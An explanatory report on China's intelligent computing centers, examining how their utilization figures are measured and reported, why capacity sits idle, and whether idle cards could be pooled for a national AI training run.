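# China's idle AI computing centers and whether they could be pooled for one national training run

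## What China's intelligent computing centers are and how the boom began

An intelligent computing center (*zhisuan zhongxin*) is a data center built around AI chips. China had just over 20 of them at the end of 2021, according to industry ministry data in Xinhua's *China accelerates building of computing infrastructure* (2022). By the middle of 2026 it had more than 500, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Local governments and companies they own paid for many of these centers, and since 2024 many have reportedly been idle or barely used. Meanwhile, China's largest AI companies cannot get enough advanced chips at home and rent computers in Southeast Asia. Could the state connect the idle centers, or take them over, and train one very large AI model on them?

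### What a center contains and how to measure it

Chinese reports count the AI chips in a center as cards. One card is one accelerator, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Huawei Ascend chip. It carries out many thousands of multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation in a neural network. A server usually holds eight cards, and a fast internal network connects the servers to each other and to storage. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, describes a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend cards and lets servers read one another's memory directly. The Chinese market took in more than 2.7 million accelerators in 2024, over 820,000 of them from Chinese suppliers.

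An ordinary data center uses mostly general-purpose processors (CPUs) to run websites, databases and payment systems. Its operator might not own the computers. Chinese telecom rules require the operator of an internet data center to provide the machine room, supporting equipment and security, and such operators charge by cabinet, floor space and bandwidth, according to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). Supercomputing centers serve scientific simulation, which often needs more precise arithmetic than AI does. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other government bodies, puts ordinary data centers, intelligent computing centers and supercomputing centers under one heading, "compute centers". Much of the confusion over how many centers China has comes from that broad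 label.

Officials state the size of a center in PFLOPS (10^15 arithmetic operations per second) or EFLOPS (10^18). The figure is the number of cards multiplied by the theoretical peak speed of each card. That speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because the same chip is faster when it works with shorter numbers. Chinese AI capacity figures normally assume 16-bit numbers (FP16), and a figure given without its precision is hard to compare with others.

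Nvidia's A100, a card from 2020, has a peak of 0.312 PFLOPS at FP16, so a 100 PFLOPS center matches about 320 A100s. CAICT's examples vary widely in size. A transport company's center in Yunnan has 100 PFLOPS, the municipal center in Wuhan has 400, and China Mobile's center in Harbin has 6,930, equivalent to roughly 22,000 A100s. These figures are theoretical peaks. A real training job spends much of its time moving data and waiting, and CAICT considers a cluster good if it uses 40 to 50 percent of its peak for useful training arithmetic. This percentage is called model FLOPS utilization, or MFU.

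A card-hour is one card available or in use for one hour, and it is the usual unit for selling computing time. CAICT found that centers quote fine-tuning and inference jobs in card-hours, but usually quote pretraining by the server and the month. Card-hours don't reflect the quality of the card. By CAICT's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s in 100 days, or 60 million card-hours. Meta trained Llama 3 on slightly more text in about 21 million card-hours, using about 16,000 of Nvidia's newer H100s for 54 days. An H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100, so fewer card-hours does not mean a smaller job. A national total in card-hours has the same weakness, because it adds together old and new chips from a dozen makers.

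### What pretraining, fine-tuning and inference need

Pretraining builds a model from raw data. The cluster splits each batch of text among groups of cards, and each group calculates how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change so that the model predicts that group's portion better. The groups then exchange these corrections, and the whole cluster applies the combined result before starting the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle many times. Because every group has to wait for the exchange, one slow link or broken card can hold up thousands of other cards.

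This is why a center needs more than size to train large models. For models of more than 100 billion parameters, CAICT calls for a high-end 10,000-card cluster, which has at least 10,000 cards on one fast internal network, can work on a single job, and has a capacity on the order of an EFLOPS or more. Pretraining takes 90 to 99 percent of the computing used to train a large model. 赵 (2026), in *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二*, reported that the National Data Administration, which oversees China's data infrastructure, counted 42 such clusters in the country at the end of 2025.

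Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, such as handling hospital records or city government paperwork, and needs far less computing power than training a model from scratch. CAICT considers a center of around 100 PFLOPS enough to fine-tune models with up to tens of billions of parameters, and most of the local centers it describes do this kind of work. The center in Hangzhou, for instance, has helped produce more than 30 industry models for local companies and universities.

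Inference means running a model to answer requests. Requests are largely independent, so an operator can spread them over many machines and sites, and a center of 100 PFLOPS is again enough to be useful. Memory, link speed and the delay the user notices matter most. CAICT gives a delay requirement of about 50 milliseconds for text chat and 200 for image generation. In its 2026 study, CAICT says that training now accounts for more than 70 percent of demand for AI computing, and it expects inference to grow to that share.

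A hundred centers of 100 PFLOPS have the same capacity on paper as one cluster of 10 EFLOPS, and they may be nearly as good for answering chatbot requests. But each center is too small to pretrain a large model on its own, so they could be used for that only if somebody found a way to make them work together.

### From stimulus to building rush

China's policy of building intelligent computing centers predates the chatbot boom. In April 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planner, included them in its definition of "new infrastructure", according to Huanqiu's *《智能计算中心规划建设指南》正式发布* (2020). China Daily's *New infrastructure projects expected to boost economy* (2020) presents the new category as a way to offset the economic damage of the coronavirus. That November the State Information Center, a government research body, published a planning guide for the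 centers with Inspur, which sells servers for them. Wuhan had its center running by May 2021.

In 2022 Beijing started "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program to concentrate data centers in western regions, where energy is cheaper, to serve eastern cities. Reuters dated the start of the building boom to this program in a July 2025 investigation. The program has eight hub regions. Four are close to users: the region around Beijing, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai, the southern coast around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and power are easier to get. In 2025 the hubs took more than 80 percent of the country's new computing capacity, according to the National Data Administration.

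After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies hurried to train their own models during 2023, just as American export controls were cutting them off from Nvidia's best cards. Anyone who could offer AI computing seemed sure of customers. In its October 2023 action plan, MIIT told the western hubs to concentrate on intelligent computing centers and set national targets of 30 centers for 2023, 40 for 2024 and 50 for 2025. The ministry gave no minimum size, so its target of 50 may not be directly comparable with the 500 centers of 2026, but the overshoot is enormous however centers are defined. In an early sign of worry, the plan also called for closer review of new projects in areas where rack occupancy, the share of installed racks that hold equipment, was below 50 percent.

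Announced projects far exceeded that plan. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that local governments and companies had announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that builders had finished at least 150 of them by the end of 2024. Small places also planned centers. Huxiu mentions one planned in Dong'e, a county in Shandong, for 1.5 billion yuan.

State investment then rose tenfold in one year, from a little over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to government procurement documents reviewed by Reuters. Another 12.4 billion had gone in by July 2025, most of it in the far-western region of Xinjiang. These sums are small next to the totals that project sponsors announce. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) puts the planned investment in 128 projects from the first quarter of 2025 alone at over 430 billion yuan. The figures are not directly comparable,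 because procurement documents omit what private and many state-owned companies spend on their own account, and an announced total may cover years of construction that never takes place.

Much of it did not. Reuters counted 11 canceled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months before its report, a rise from about one a month to more than five. The NDRC had meanwhile begun a nationwide assessment. It tightened the review of projects planned after March 20, 2025, and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. According to a person familiar with the matter, it also wanted new projects to show a purchase agreement for their computing power and a minimum level of use.

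Construction has nevertheless continued. In July 2026, work started on a 5.1 billion yuan center in Qingyang, in the Gansu hub. The center is designed for 100,000 cards, with 8,860 racks in its first phase.

### Why counts range from 500 to 7,000

Articles about idle centers use very different totals, often without saying what they cover.

| Count | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Clusters of at least 10,000 cards, end of 2025 | 赵 |
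| Nearly 300 | Intelligent computing center projects, in 29 provinces | Huxiu |
| 458 | Tenders related to intelligent computing centers in 2024 | Huxiu |
| Over 500 | Data center projects announced in 2023 and 2024 | MIT Technology Review |
| Over 500 | Intelligent computing centers in use, June 2026 | Huxiu |
| At least 7,000 | Computing centers with a ministry license, June 2025 | Reuters |

The two figures of "over 500" match only by coincidence. One is the number of announced projects, including some that sponsors later dropped or never began, and the other is the number of working centers, including some that date from before 2023. Counts of tenders aren't comparable with either figure, because one center can issue several.

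The figure of 7,000 comes from Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, who gave it at a conference in June 2025. Reuters doesn't break it down, but most of the 7,000 must be ordinary data centers. Jiangsu province alone had 284 data centers operating at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). A rented machine room for web servers may well be half empty, but it would still contribute nothing to training an AI model. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an article from a Shanghai news site, raises this objection to an estimate passed on by JPMorgan that up to 80 percent of China's data centers could be idle.

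Intelligent computing centers are a minority of China's licensed sites, but AI computing made up about 95 percent of the country's computing power in June 2026, according to the Yicai commentator 郭 (2026) in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*. The question of pooling capacity for one training run therefore concerns the 500 or so intelligent computing centers, and the thousands of other licensed sites hardly matter.

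Local governments own only some of the 500. According to Guo, the three state telecom companies have 28 percent of the market, public cloud companies such as Alibaba have 25 percent and specialized computing providers have 22 percent. That leaves about a quarter for the platforms of companies owned by a city, county or province. Many of these companies are investment vehicles that already carry heavy debts. The eastern provinces have 55.9 percent of AI computing capacity and the western ones 32.6 percent, so only part of the stock fits the common image of empty halls in the desert.

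### How much capacity there is

MIIT publishes a national total for AI computing, which has grown very quickly. CAICT puts it at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025, and it doubled to 1,590 by the end of that year. A vice minister announced 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). The total for the end of June was 2,185 EFLOPS, 177 percent more than a year before (周 and 唐, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, 2026). The newest figure is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026 (Xinhua, *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%*, 2026).

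The total covers all AI computing in China, from Alibaba's busiest clusters to county centers with no customers. It measures theoretical peak capacity, not how much of it is used. Counted capacity more than tripled between June 2025 and September 2026, so reports of idle centers from 2024 and early 2025 describe at most about 30 percent of what existed in September 2026.

The series is probably right about the general scale, but small differences between one date and the next carry little information. Xinhua's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026) gives 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July 2026, while Huxiu credits the same number to the National Data Administration and dates it to June. Combined with MIIT's figures, the July date would mean growth of 265 EFLOPS in one month and then only 142 in the next two. Construction may be that uneven, but it seems more likely that the two agencies count somewhat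 differently. 谷 reported that IDC, a market research firm, and Inspur expected 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025; the official figure was about 50% higher.

### Why idle centers look like a reserve

In this report, a national run is a hypothetical project in which the state directs the pretraining of one frontier model, one that matches the best in the world, using computing capacity from many owners. Beijing's known plans are more modest. It aims to connect centers so that they can sell their surplus capacity.

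Pooling the idle centers is attractive partly because the cards are already in China, so export controls can no longer stop them. Public bodies also own many of the emptiest centers and lose money on them every month. Published estimates put average use of intelligent computing centers at around 30 percent. If that rate applied to the whole September total, about 1,800 EFLOPS would be unused, more than 200 times the 7.8 EFLOPS peak of the cluster that trained GPT-4.

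However, GPT-4 is an old yardstick, since OpenAI finished pretraining it in 2022. According to CAICT, the training compute for leading models grows 4.1 times a year. At that pace, the requirement is about 70 times larger after three years and about 280 times larger after four. Even if every unused card in China were part of one perfect cluster, the idle capacity that could cover hundreds of GPT-4-sized runs would cover only a handful of current frontier runs, or less than one.

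## How to read a report that centers are idle

The estimate of 1,800 unused EFLOPS depends on one number, an average use of about 30 percent. That could describe a center where 30 of every 100 cards are working and 70 are free, or one where 50 are working at 60 percent of their peak speed, which is respectable for AI training, and 50 are free. Most articles that repeat the figure don't make clear which case it describes.

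### How the figures reached the press

The English-language reports of autumn 2024 contained very few measurements. Light Reading's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) relayed findings from Chinese media investigations that builders had put up too much capacity, overestimated demand and lacked the skills to run complex AI work. It gave no utilization rate. Its most concrete number was the annual cost of a center with 1,250 servers, which could be up to 1 billion yuan, mostly for power and depreciation.

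In *Tech war*, an October 2024 article for the South China Morning Post, Che reports a utilization rate of less than 5 percent for the CPUs of privately held servers. The figure comes from a State Information Center study of public cloud services. Because the article is about AI data centers, a reader can easily mistake it for the share of AI cards in use. Companies often buy enough servers to handle their busiest hour, so low average use is common. Guo gives a rate of 10 to 15 percent for general-purpose company centers. Che gives no rate for AI centers but cites Helen Fang, head of industrial research at HSBC, who said that some government-backed companies had built data centers that now sat idle.

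The 80 percent figure first appeared in the English-language press in March 2025, when MIT Technology Review, crediting the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, reported that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. "Up to" means the figure is a maximum. It also covers only new capacity, where low use is least surprising because a center that has just opened may still be looking for customers.

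In a July 2025 article about centers backed by local governments, Reuters cited four sources who put utilization at around 20 to 30 percent. The article does not define utilization. Four people who agree are better evidence than one, but people in the same industry may have heard the same estimate.

Several more figures followed in 2026. Guancha cited a calculation by Inspur's AI research institute that intelligent computing centers use about 30 percent of their computing power on average. Guo gives what looks like the same number, but describes it as average GPU utilization in 2025 and credits it to CAICT, Inspur and MIIT together. Neither article reports how many centers Inspur examined or what it measured. Huxiu adds two rates, under 30 percent from Tencent Cloud and 36.8 percent from CAICT. These are more useful because they come with the underlying numbers.

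The 80 percent figure also reappeared in 2026, in an estimate that JPMorgan passed on and Guancha disputes. This is probably the March 2025 claim with "newly built computing resources" changed to "data centers". The change matters because if 80 percent of sites were idle and most of those were small, the idle share of capacity could be far below 80 percent. Retelling can also soften a claim, as when Guancha presents the Reuters figure as an estimate for "some" data centers, a limit that Reuters did not state.

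Electricity use gives a rough check on the broad claim that 80 percent of China's data centers are idle. China's computing centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Guancha. 赵 reported more than 13.73 million standard racks in operating facilities at the end of 2025, and Chinese statistics normally count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts. The largest sites draw 1.34 units of power for each unit that reaches the computers. If every site did the same and ran all its racks at full power all year, the total would be about 400 billion kilowatt-hours. Actual use was about 42 percent of that, or somewhat more allowing for racks added during the year. It is hard to see how four-fifths of the data centers could have been switched off, unless those centers were very small or had never opened. This is weak evidence about AI cards in particular, because the figures include ordinary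 data centers and a card waiting for work still draws power.

### Five meanings of "utilization"

Guancha distinguishes five measures that people in the industry use, often under the same name.

| Measure | What it shows | What a high value can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy (上架率) | Share of installed racks that hold equipment | Servers that nobody uses |
| Powered-on share (开机率) | Share of installed equipment that is running | Cards that are on but have no work |
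| Card load (GPU利用率) | How busy the running cards are | Slow or badly organized jobs |
| Effective training use (有效训练利用率) | How much of the cards' capability goes into useful training work | Work that earns no money |
| Paid use (商业利用率) | Share of capacity that brings in orders and revenue | Rented cards that do almost nothing |

Paid use of a center can differ greatly from the load on its cards. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing provider DataCanvas, told the China Securities Journal in June 2026 that, apart from companies that build foundation models, the great majority of customers find it hard to get above 20 percent GPU use in a single application. He compared these customers to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. Fang has an interest in a low number because DataCanvas sells a remedy. The company bills customers for the computing they consume. One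 unit is 312 teraFLOPS for one hour, equal to an A100 running at its theoretical peak for that hour.

If a center has rented out every card but its customers use them at 20 percent, the owner can report full utilization and an engineer can report that the cards are 80 percent idle, and both will be right. Paratera, a company that rents out computing power, had utilization of 90 to 95 percent in 2025, according to its chief operating officer, whom Huxiu quotes. Because Paratera is a rental business, the figure probably refers to the capacity customers paid for, and it is little evidence of how heavily the cards were used.

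Rented cards are not available for a national run even when they are idle. An operator might fit small jobs into the gaps, but pretraining needs whole cards for weeks at a time, so the state would have to buy out or break the leases. Without disrupting customers, the state could use only cards that are installed, working and not promised to anyone. None of the five measures directly gives the number of such cards.

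### How 71.4 percent and 30 percent can both be right

On July 20, 2026, MIIT reported that 71.4 percent of racks in computing facilities nationwide had equipment in them. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) called this the "overall utilization rate," which seems to contradict the reports of idle centers. But 周 and 唐 reported the same figure in Chinese as *shangjialü*, or rack occupancy, which doesn't measure whether the equipment was being used.

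The official figure also covers ordinary data centers, whereas the 30 percent is for intelligent computing centers. If those centers matched the national average for racks and used 30 percent of what they had installed, both published numbers would be correct, and the centers would be using about 21 percent of their planned capacity. Guo describes such a gap at clusters of 10,000 cards or more, which generally have over 70 percent of their racks filled but use only 25 to 40 percent of their servers' capacity.

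The same confusion affects comparisons with other countries. Guo contrasts China's 36.8 percent utilization with an expected vacancy rate of about 1 percent in North American data centers. Vacancy measures space without a tenant, so the closest Chinese figure is the 28.6 percent of racks without equipment. The gap between 1 and 28.6 percent is still wide, but much narrower than the gap between 1 percent vacant and 63 percent unused.

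A case that Guancha takes from the newspaper Science and Technology Daily shows how the measures combine. A center of about 1,000 cards in a western city had filled less than 50 percent of its racks, and actual use of the installed servers was below 30 percent. Taking both limits as exact values gives:

0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15

The center therefore uses at most 15 percent of its planned capacity. Of the other 85 percentage points, 50 are empty racks, which would add nothing to a pool because they contain no cards. Only 35 are installed capacity without work. If the plan was for 1,000 cards, the center has about 500, and the equivalent of 350 are unused. There may be fewer than 350 free cards, because the center may be running many cards lightly instead of leaving some completely idle.

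For the same building, an article that multiplies the two rates will give 15 percent, while one that quotes only the second rate will give 30 percent. The 15 percent figure helps someone judge whether the investment was sensible, but the 30 percent figure is a better starting point for someone who wants to borrow cards.

### Why a busy cluster can look half idle

Tencent Cloud's rate is also a product of two factors, but different ones. Zhang Jin, who heads the company's solutions business, presented it at an industry conference in Shanghai in 2026. As Huxiu reports it, the formula is:

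productive computing = rated computing × speed factor × load factor

The speed factor reflects how fast the cards run and averages 0.6. The load factor reflects how full they are and averages 0.5. Multiplying the two leaves 30 of every 100 units of rated computing.

Huxiu concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power goes to waste. Zhang's factors imply that half of the capacity, or 50 units of every 100, has no load. The other 50 units are working but lose 40 percent of their speed, which accounts for the remaining 20. Another user could not borrow those 20 units, because they belong to cards that are already busy. The operator can recover some of them only by making the jobs run more efficiently. The causes Tencent lists are technical problems that reduce this efficiency. Losing 0.1 percent of data packets on the network can cut the efficiency of a large training job by about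 half. In inference, fragmented memory can keep new requests out of a card that still has room, and cards pause as the two stages of processing a request alternate.

A center with 100 cards and a load factor of 0.5 may not have 50 free cards. The load factor would also be 0.5 if every card were half loaded.

Some loss of speed is unavoidable. For training, engineers usually express it through model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a cluster's theoretical peak that goes into useful arithmetic. They multiply the number of tokens (pieces of text) the cluster processes per second by the operations the model needs for each token, then divide by the cluster's peak operations per second. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

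A cluster of 1,000 A100s has a combined peak of 312 PFLOPS. Training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about 60 billion operations per token. If the cluster processes 2.34 million tokens per second, it does about 140 PFLOPS of useful arithmetic, so its MFU is 45 percent.

Every card is in use during this job. A standard monitoring tool could show all of them as close to 100 percent busy, because Nvidia's usual measure of GPU utilization counts the time a card spends running any program. The missing 55 percent goes into fetching numbers from memory, waiting for other cards, periodically saving the state of the model and, after a breakdown, repeating the work done since the last save.

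This is why CAICT regards an MFU of 40 to 50 percent as good. Equipment makers sometimes advertise more. According to Huanqiu, Lenovo said that its software had achieved over 60 percent in Qingyang, on 142 servers with about 1,000 cards, and had restarted training within a minute of faults that its engineers deliberately introduced. This was Lenovo's own demonstration, and it used a tenth of the cards in a 10,000-card cluster for post-training, the refinement of an already trained model, in this case one from DeepSeek. Larger clusters have more connections to wait for and more parts that can fail, so the result is a poor guide to what a big pretraining run would achieve.

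Any utilization rate that includes speed depends on model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a card's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. If every AI card in China trained models day and night at an MFU of 45 percent, a formula based on theoretical peak would give the country a score of 45. If that is the practical maximum, a score of 30 would mean the country was using two-thirds of its practical capacity.

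It also casts some doubt on Tencent's formula. If "rated computing" means the peak on the specification sheet, as Huxiu explains it, an average speed factor of 0.6 would make the typical Chinese center more efficient than a cluster that CAICT considers good. Either Zhang measured speed against an easier standard, or 0.6 and 0.5 are round numbers meant as an illustration. Either way, the resulting 30 percent is not reliable as a precise national measurement.

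### What the card-hour figure covers

CAICT's 36.8 percent looks like the most reliable of the national figures because it is a ratio of two quantities. Huxiu reports them as about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing available in China in 2025 and 1.4 billion used, which leaves 2.4 billion unused.

The 36.8 percent figure is hard to trace to CAICT, though. Huxiu does not name a document. Guo calls the figure the country's actual utilization rate and attributes it, along with several other numbers, to the combined data of MIIT, CAICT, IDC and Inspur. CAICT's 2026 study of computing services contains neither the percentage nor the two totals, although it would be a likely source because it promotes the card-hour as a standard unit for trading computing power.

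Huxiu prints the 3.8 billion as 共算量 ("shared computing"), which is quite likely a typing error for 供算量 ("supplied computing"). 共 and 供 have the same spelling in pinyin, the system most people use to type Chinese, and "supplied" pairs naturally with the "used" computing in the same sentence. If the printed word is right, though, the total may include only capacity that its owners have made available to others.

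The size of the total is more helpful than the wording, because 3.8 billion card-hours is too few to cover all of China's cards. A card that is available all year provides 8,760 card-hours, so the total corresponds to about 434,000 cards, while China took in more than 2.7 million accelerators in 2024 alone. Official capacity figures also imply a much larger stock. Measured in A100s, the 788 EFLOPS of June 2025 equal about 2.5 million cards, or 22 billion card-hours a year, and the 1,590 EFLOPS that 赵 reported for the end of the year equal about 45 billion. This conversion is crude because many real cards are faster or slower than an A100, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the national stock down to 434,000 cards.

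So the 3.8 billion must cover only part of China's AI computing, whichever character is correct. It may be the capacity registered on public platforms. CAICT writes that the national platform for connecting computing centers has gathered more than 100 EFLOPS. A100s providing 100 EFLOPS all year would supply 2.8 billion card-hours, which is the same order of magnitude as 3.8 billion. The total might equally be an estimate of all the computing that Chinese providers offer for rent. Either would exclude clusters that large AI companies run for their own use.

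"Used" is also unclear. In a market that trades in card-hours, a used hour may be one that a customer booked, even if the card then did nothing. The hour may also not be AI work, since CAICT's study counts cloud desktops, which are personal computers that run in a data center, as part of a consumer market for card-hours.

If the 3.8 billion figure leaves out the companies' own clusters, a utilization rate of 36.8 percent is probably too low for the country as a whole. Guancha reports that high-end capacity remains tight at Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and the three state telecom companies. Guo's claim that more than 60 percent of national AI computing is idle therefore goes further than the card-hour data allow. The data still show a large surplus in the part of the market they cover.

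Huxiu presents the figures from Tencent, Inspur and CAICT as independent evidence for the same conclusion. All three figures indicate that China has built much more computing capacity than it uses. But the fact that they are all close to 30 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tencent multiplied speed by load, CAICT apparently divided one total of card-hours by another, and Inspur's method is unknown. If CAICT's cards also lost 40 percent of their speed, Tencent's method would put CAICT's figure at 22 percent.

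A national average also hides variation between centers. In its 2025 report on AI infrastructure, CAICT noted large differences in load between facilities and singled out those led by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to deliver more value.

### How growth lowers the average

Rapid construction pushes all these rates down for a while, even when demand is healthy. Beijing Sinnet, a listed data center company, brought a record 26,000 new racks into service in 2025, and Huxiu puts the company's overall rack occupancy at only about 60 percent. Some of the empty racks may just be too new to have tenants, though others may never be rented.

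New centers could considerably lower the national average utilization rate. AI capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, so about half of year-end capacity was less than six months old. If the older half had been 70 percent busy and the newer half completely empty, the average would have been 35 percent. Nobody has shown that this happened, and reports of unused centers go back to 2024, before most of the new capacity existed. But a single average can't distinguish centers that are filling up from centers that have failed, which requires utilization rates for the same centers at two dates.

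Rapid growth also makes even recent figures outdated. Xinhua reported that capacity rose 146 percent in the year to September 2026, so a utilization rate from September 2025 covers about 40 percent of the capacity in place a year later.

### A checklist for new figures

1. Find out what the percentage is a share of: racks, sites, cards, card-hours or theoretical peak. If the Chinese text has 上架率, the figure is rack occupancy, whatever the translation calls it.
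2. Check which centers it covers. A rate for all data centers, or only for new ones, can't stand in for China's AI centers as a whole.
3. Separate empty racks from idle cards.
4. Ask whether "used" means rented or working. A rented card may be doing nothing and still be unavailable.
5. If the rate takes speed into account, compare it with the 40 to 50 percent that a good training cluster achieves.
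6. Trace the number to whoever first published it, and look for a sample and a method. Five articles with the same 30 percent may have one source between them.
7. Note the date of the measurement, which can be a year or more before the date of the article, and compare it with how much capacity China has added since.

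## How to find out which centers are idle and why

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost none of the cards in Alibaba Cloud's servers were idle. Huxiu repeated his remark in September 2026 and added that more than half of China's roughly 500 intelligent computing centers stood empty. Huxiu gives no count to support "more than half" and may have inferred it from the average utilization rate of 30 percent, which doesn't show how many centers are empty. But the contrast is real. In July, Liang (2026) reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that China lacks advanced capacity while part of its lower-grade capacity goes unused.

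Shortage and surplus can exist together because one hour of chip time often can't replace another. Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, explained the mismatch at a conference in November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Training needs large clusters, while inference needs small units. Capacity is tight at busy hours and idle at others, and there is no off-peak price to spread the load. Customers are mostly in places that lack power, rather than where it is cheap.

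The first things to check when finding out why a center is idle are who owns it, where it is, how many cards it has and who made them.

### Which groups have idle cards

Guo published the most detailed breakdown in October 2026, using data from MIIT, CAICT and Inspur. The table combines this breakdown with rates from other sources.

| Group | Reported use | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| State telecom companies | No rate published | Profitable overall |
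| Cloud companies | Almost no idle cards at Alibaba | Moving from loss to profit |
| Computing service firms | 90–95% at Paratera; leading projects 70–80% leased in advance | Leaders profit, small firms lose money |
| Local state companies | No rate published; among the main holders of idle capacity, according to Guo | Long-term losses at most centers of about 1,000 cards |
| Clusters of 10,000 cards or more | Over 70% of racks filled; 25–40% of server capacity used | Six to eight years to recover the investment |
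| Centers of about 1,000 cards, leading projects | 60–85% | Good profits |
| Centers of about 1,000 cards, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45% | Long-term losses |
| Centers of fewer than 500 cards | No rate published | Price war, mostly losses |
| Centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend cards | Close to full load | New capacity already booked |
| Centers with other brands | Mostly idle | No figures |

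The table's rows overlap. For example, a city-owned center in Gansu with 1,000 cards from a minor brand belongs to four groups. Guo has no figures for such combinations, so the table can't show whether owner, size, region or brand matters most.

Guo also doesn't define "use," so a 10,000-card cluster at 25 to 40 percent use could be busy with training or mostly free. Clusters of both kinds probably exist. The largest internet companies run their own clusters at full load, according to the Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026). But Guo warns that a new 10,000-card cluster is very likely to lose money for its first two or three years.

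The regional figures show a surplus in the west and elsewhere. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes each region serves only its own customers and the country as a whole uses 30 percent of its capacity.

| Region | Share of AI capacity | Estimated share of demand | Implied use |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% | 40% |
| Center | 10.6% | 12% | 34% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% | 10% |
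| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% | 100% |

On these assumptions, idle capacity in the east would equal 34% of national capacity, and idle capacity in the west 29%. A larger share of the west's capacity is idle, but the east has so much more capacity that it could hold as many idle cards. The demand shares are market estimates, and western centers also serve eastern customers, so the true gap between the regions must be smaller than the table implies.

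The difference between brands matters most to anyone who hopes to pool idle cards. Guo reports that some high-end cards are still worth 70 percent of their original price after five years of depreciation. Customers have already taken most of the cards they want, so a large share of the cards in an idle pool would be those they avoid.

### How serious the shortage is

Tencent invested 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, only 3 percent more than the year before and less than it had planned. Its president, Liu Chiping, said the company wanted to buy cards but could not get them for a long time, according to the China Securities Journal. The Economic Daily reports that one leading model company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had nearly run out of computing capacity.

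Domestic factories can't fill the gap. Huxiu estimates that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced lines, against demand for at least 4.2 million. Huawei gets about 43 percent of that output and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, about 11 percent.

Chinese companies therefore rent computers abroad. The chips never enter China, and Huxiu says that current export controls don't forbid engineers in China from using them over a network, although this opening is narrowing. Investment in data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor has reached $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing, and ByteDance alone has invested more than $2.1 billion. According to Huxiu, companies go abroad because foreign centers have faster chips and pretraining needs very stable hardware. This suggests that the empty centers in China can't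 do the same work.

Growth in the use of AI models is also cited as proof of the shortage, but it is weaker evidence. CAICT quotes the National Data Administration's count of tokens processed in China: 100 billion a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Suppose that the average model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter:

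140 trillion tokens × 60 billion operations ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 97 EFLOPS

China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI capacity that month. Cards that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory, so the capacity needed could be several times 97 EFLOPS. Even 500 EFLOPS, though, would be little more than a quarter of the total. The number of tokens shows that demand is growing very fast, but not that the country as a whole is short of chips.

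Guo's estimate of the gap has a similar problem. Guo puts 2026 demand for high-end AI computing at about 2,577 EFLOPS, roughly 17 percent more than the 2,185 EFLOPS available in June. By the end of September China had 2,592 EFLOPS, slightly more than Guo's estimate of demand. Companies were still short of capacity because they need high-end cards in large clusters, and the total counts every kind of card.

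### Officials get credit for building

Beijing wants China to be able to supply its own computing. Local officials have to turn that goal into something their superiors can inspect, and Huxiu argues that a computing center is ideal for this. The investment is a definite sum, anyone can count the racks, and the opening makes the news.

Superiors then judge the project by money invested, number of racks, PFLOPS and completion of the plan. A company that runs AI models would judge it by card-hours, cluster stability and the cost of a million tokens, so a center without customers can score full marks on the official list. Cities also tend to choose the same industries. Researchers at the news company Yicai found AI in the new five-year plans of 119 cities (China has 293 prefecture-level cities), and more than 90 cities had chosen almost every one of the 20 most popular industries.

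Huxiu describes a computing park in western China that used less than half of its capacity over the year and loses on the order of 10 million yuan a year. Its new hall for 100,000 domestic cards has equipment in fewer than 20 percent of the racks.

Official ambition alone doesn't explain idleness, because CAICT describes two public centers in small places that are in use. One of them is in Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai. Since it opened in January 2023, it has had more than 80 percent of its computing in use and has run over 10,000 jobs for about 40 organizations. It combines AI computing with scientific supercomputing, which gives it a second group of customers.

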